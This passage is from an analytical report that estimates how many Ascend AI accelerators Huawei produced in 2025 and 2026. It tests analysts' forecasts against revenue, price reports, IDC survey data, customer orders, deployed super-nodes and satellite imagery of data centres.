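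Nvidia benefits if Washington believes that Huawei is replacing it in China. Jensen Huang has said that Nvidia's share there has dropped to zero and that US export policy has largely backfired. Reporting high output helps Huawei reassure customers who are deciding whether to rely on Ascend, but publishing a detailed count would help investigators trace its foreign dies and memory.

### Testing the estimates against revenue

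The *Financial Times* report, as Reuters summarises it, put Huawei's AI chip revenue at $7.5 billion in 2025 and about $12 billion in 2026. Dividing the 2025 revenue by each estimate of output gives the average price that Huawei must have charged:

| Estimate for 2025 | Accelerators | Revenue per accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 | $37,500 |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans | 300,000–400,000 | $18,800–25,000 |
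| Mizuho | 700,000 | $10,700 |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | $9,300 |

Reliable 2025 prices for the 910B and 910C are scarce, but prices for the 950s are better reported. RTHK (2026) gives the price of a 950PR as 50,000 to 70,000 yuan (roughly $7,500 to $10,400). Reuters reported in September 2026 that Huawei had raised the price of a 950DT card to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,300).

The lowest estimate fits these prices badly because it implies that Huawei charged as much for an average 910B or 910C in 2025 as it asked for its newest accelerator a year later, after memory prices had risen sharply. The SemiAnalysis estimate implies an average price within the 950PR's range, which is much more plausible.

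Revenue can't rule out the estimates in between. Morgan Stanley assumed a price of 50,000 yuan for a 910B. If a 910C cost twice as much, revenue of $7.5 billion would correspond to about a million dies, enough for about 550,000 accelerators with SemiAnalysis's mix of models or 700,000 with the mix inferred from Bloomberg. The true number could be lower if the revenue also includes server parts, or higher if Huawei didn't count chips it installed in its own cloud.

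For 2026, the same check casts doubt on Epoch AI's forecast. Revenue of $12 billion and output of 1.5 million accelerators give an average price of $8,000, about 15% below the 2025 average, although prices rose during the year. The prices for each model make the mismatch clearer. The 910C's price in this table is the one that SemiAnalysis's 2025 mix implies if a 910C costs twice as much as a 910B:

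| Model | Epoch AI's forecast for 2026 | Price | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | $7,500–10,400 | $5.6–7.8 billion |
| 910C | 430,000 | $10,300 | $4.4 billion |
| 950DT | 320,000 | $20,000–37,300 | $6.4–11.9 billion |
| Total | 1.5 million | | $16.4–24.1 billion |

The lower 950DT price is Epoch AI's assumption. It is probably too low, because Reuters says the September price was 20% to 50% above Huawei's quote from two months earlier, which puts the earlier price at about $25,000 to $31,000.

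Without any 950DTs, the total is $10.0 to $12.2 billion, close to Huawei's revenue forecast. The simplest explanation is that the forecast included very few 950DTs. The forecast dates from about 1 May and covers orders Huawei had already received, mostly for the 950PR. Later orders for the 950DT could have raised revenue above $12 billion, but only if Huawei delivered the chips by year-end.

### Surveys, accounts, orders and satellite images

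IDC's survey is the best available count for 2025 because it covers the whole market. According to Khaleej Times' summary, Chinese customers received about four million accelerator cards that year. Nvidia supplied 2.2 million, AMD about 160,000 and Chinese companies 1.65 million. Huawei was the largest Chinese supplier, followed by Alibaba's T-Head with 265,000 cards. Baidu's Kunlunxin and Cambricon each shipped about 116,000.

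The total depends on what IDC counts as an accelerator. DIGITIMES expects Chinese companies to ship 2.123 million high-end accelerators in 2026, 136% more than in 2025. That implies about 900,000 in 2025, little more than half of IDC's total. If both firms are right, many of the cards in IDC's survey aren't high-end. Huawei's 812,000 may include weaker chips too. Otherwise, Huawei would account for about 90% of DIGITIMES's total for 2025, and DIGITIMES puts its share at only "more than 50%" in 2026.

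IDC's figure for Huawei is also close to those of SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI, although those two aren't independent of each other. IDC's survey is a separate source, but analysts can't check how much of its data comes from Huawei.

Company accounts are more reliable than anonymous reports, but they rarely show how many accelerators are being made. SMIC could move thousands of wafers a month from phone chips to Ascend dies without changing its total output. TSMC's accounts recorded sales to Sophgo, with no sign that Huawei was getting the dies. Tom's Hardware found no HBM project in CXMT's prospectus, even though the company is reportedly making trial runs of HBM3E. The accounts of packaging companies, such as SJ Semiconductor, are more useful because packaging is nearer the end of accelerator production.

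Orders measure demand. The Information reported that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered hundreds of thousands of Huawei's 950PR chips ahead of the launch of DeepSeek's V4 model, and that the chip's price had risen by 20% in a few weeks. The price rise suggests customers wanted more chips than Huawei could supply. Buyers who expect a shortage may also order more than they need, so total orders can overstate what Huawei will deliver.

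Installed systems give a minimum for past production. City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026) reports that customers had deployed more than 1,000 910C super-nodes by September 2026. If each has 384 accelerators, they contain at least 384,000 910Cs. This total built up over more than a year and excludes 910Cs in ordinary servers. It is compatible with every estimate in the table except perhaps the lowest, which fits only if Huawei made many of the chips in 2024 or 2026.

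Huawei's statements about newer systems are less consistent. In September 2026 it said the Ascend 950 super-node had entered large-scale commercial use, although Xu said large 950DT systems were still being tested.

Satellite images can provide evidence that doesn't depend on Huawei. Analysts can estimate a data centre's power supply from its cooling equipment and substations, then work out how many accelerators it could run. Epoch AI studied Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia in November 2026. A 100-megawatt site could run about 50,000 910Cs at CloudMatrix's efficiency. But the images don't show whether the racks are full, which chips they hold or when those chips were made. Huawei's 2025 output would need roughly 1.4 gigawatts, so analysts would have to find many sites before they could check a national total.

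### Output in 2026

By early December 2026, nobody had published how many Ascends Huawei had made that year. Huawei's admission that it can't keep up with demand doesn't show how many it made, because a company can fall short of demand at any level of output. Xu's claim that Ascend outsells Nvidia in China doesn't show this either, since Huawei acknowledged that data on Nvidia's share were hard to collect, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). IDC put Huawei's market share for the first half of the year at 28% and the combined share of all foreign companies at about 36%. On those figures, Xu's claim holds only if AMD and other foreign companies had more than about 8%, and AMD had just 4% in 2025.

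The evidence suggests that Huawei will produce fewer than the 1.5 million accelerators that Epoch AI forecast. Most of the 240,000 950DTs that depend on Chinese HBM probably won't be finished in time. Without any 950DTs, the total falls to 1.18 million, which fits Huawei's expected revenue. DIGITIMES's forecast gives Huawei at least 1.06 million.

Even a total of about 1.1 million assumes that Huawei nearly met its target of 750,000 950PRs, and no independent source has confirmed that it did. If the March date referred to the first wafers and SMIC took eight months to turn them into finished chips, Huawei's total for the year could be well under a million. IDC's survey for 2025 became public in April 2026, so a comparable count for 2026 may not appear until spring 2027.
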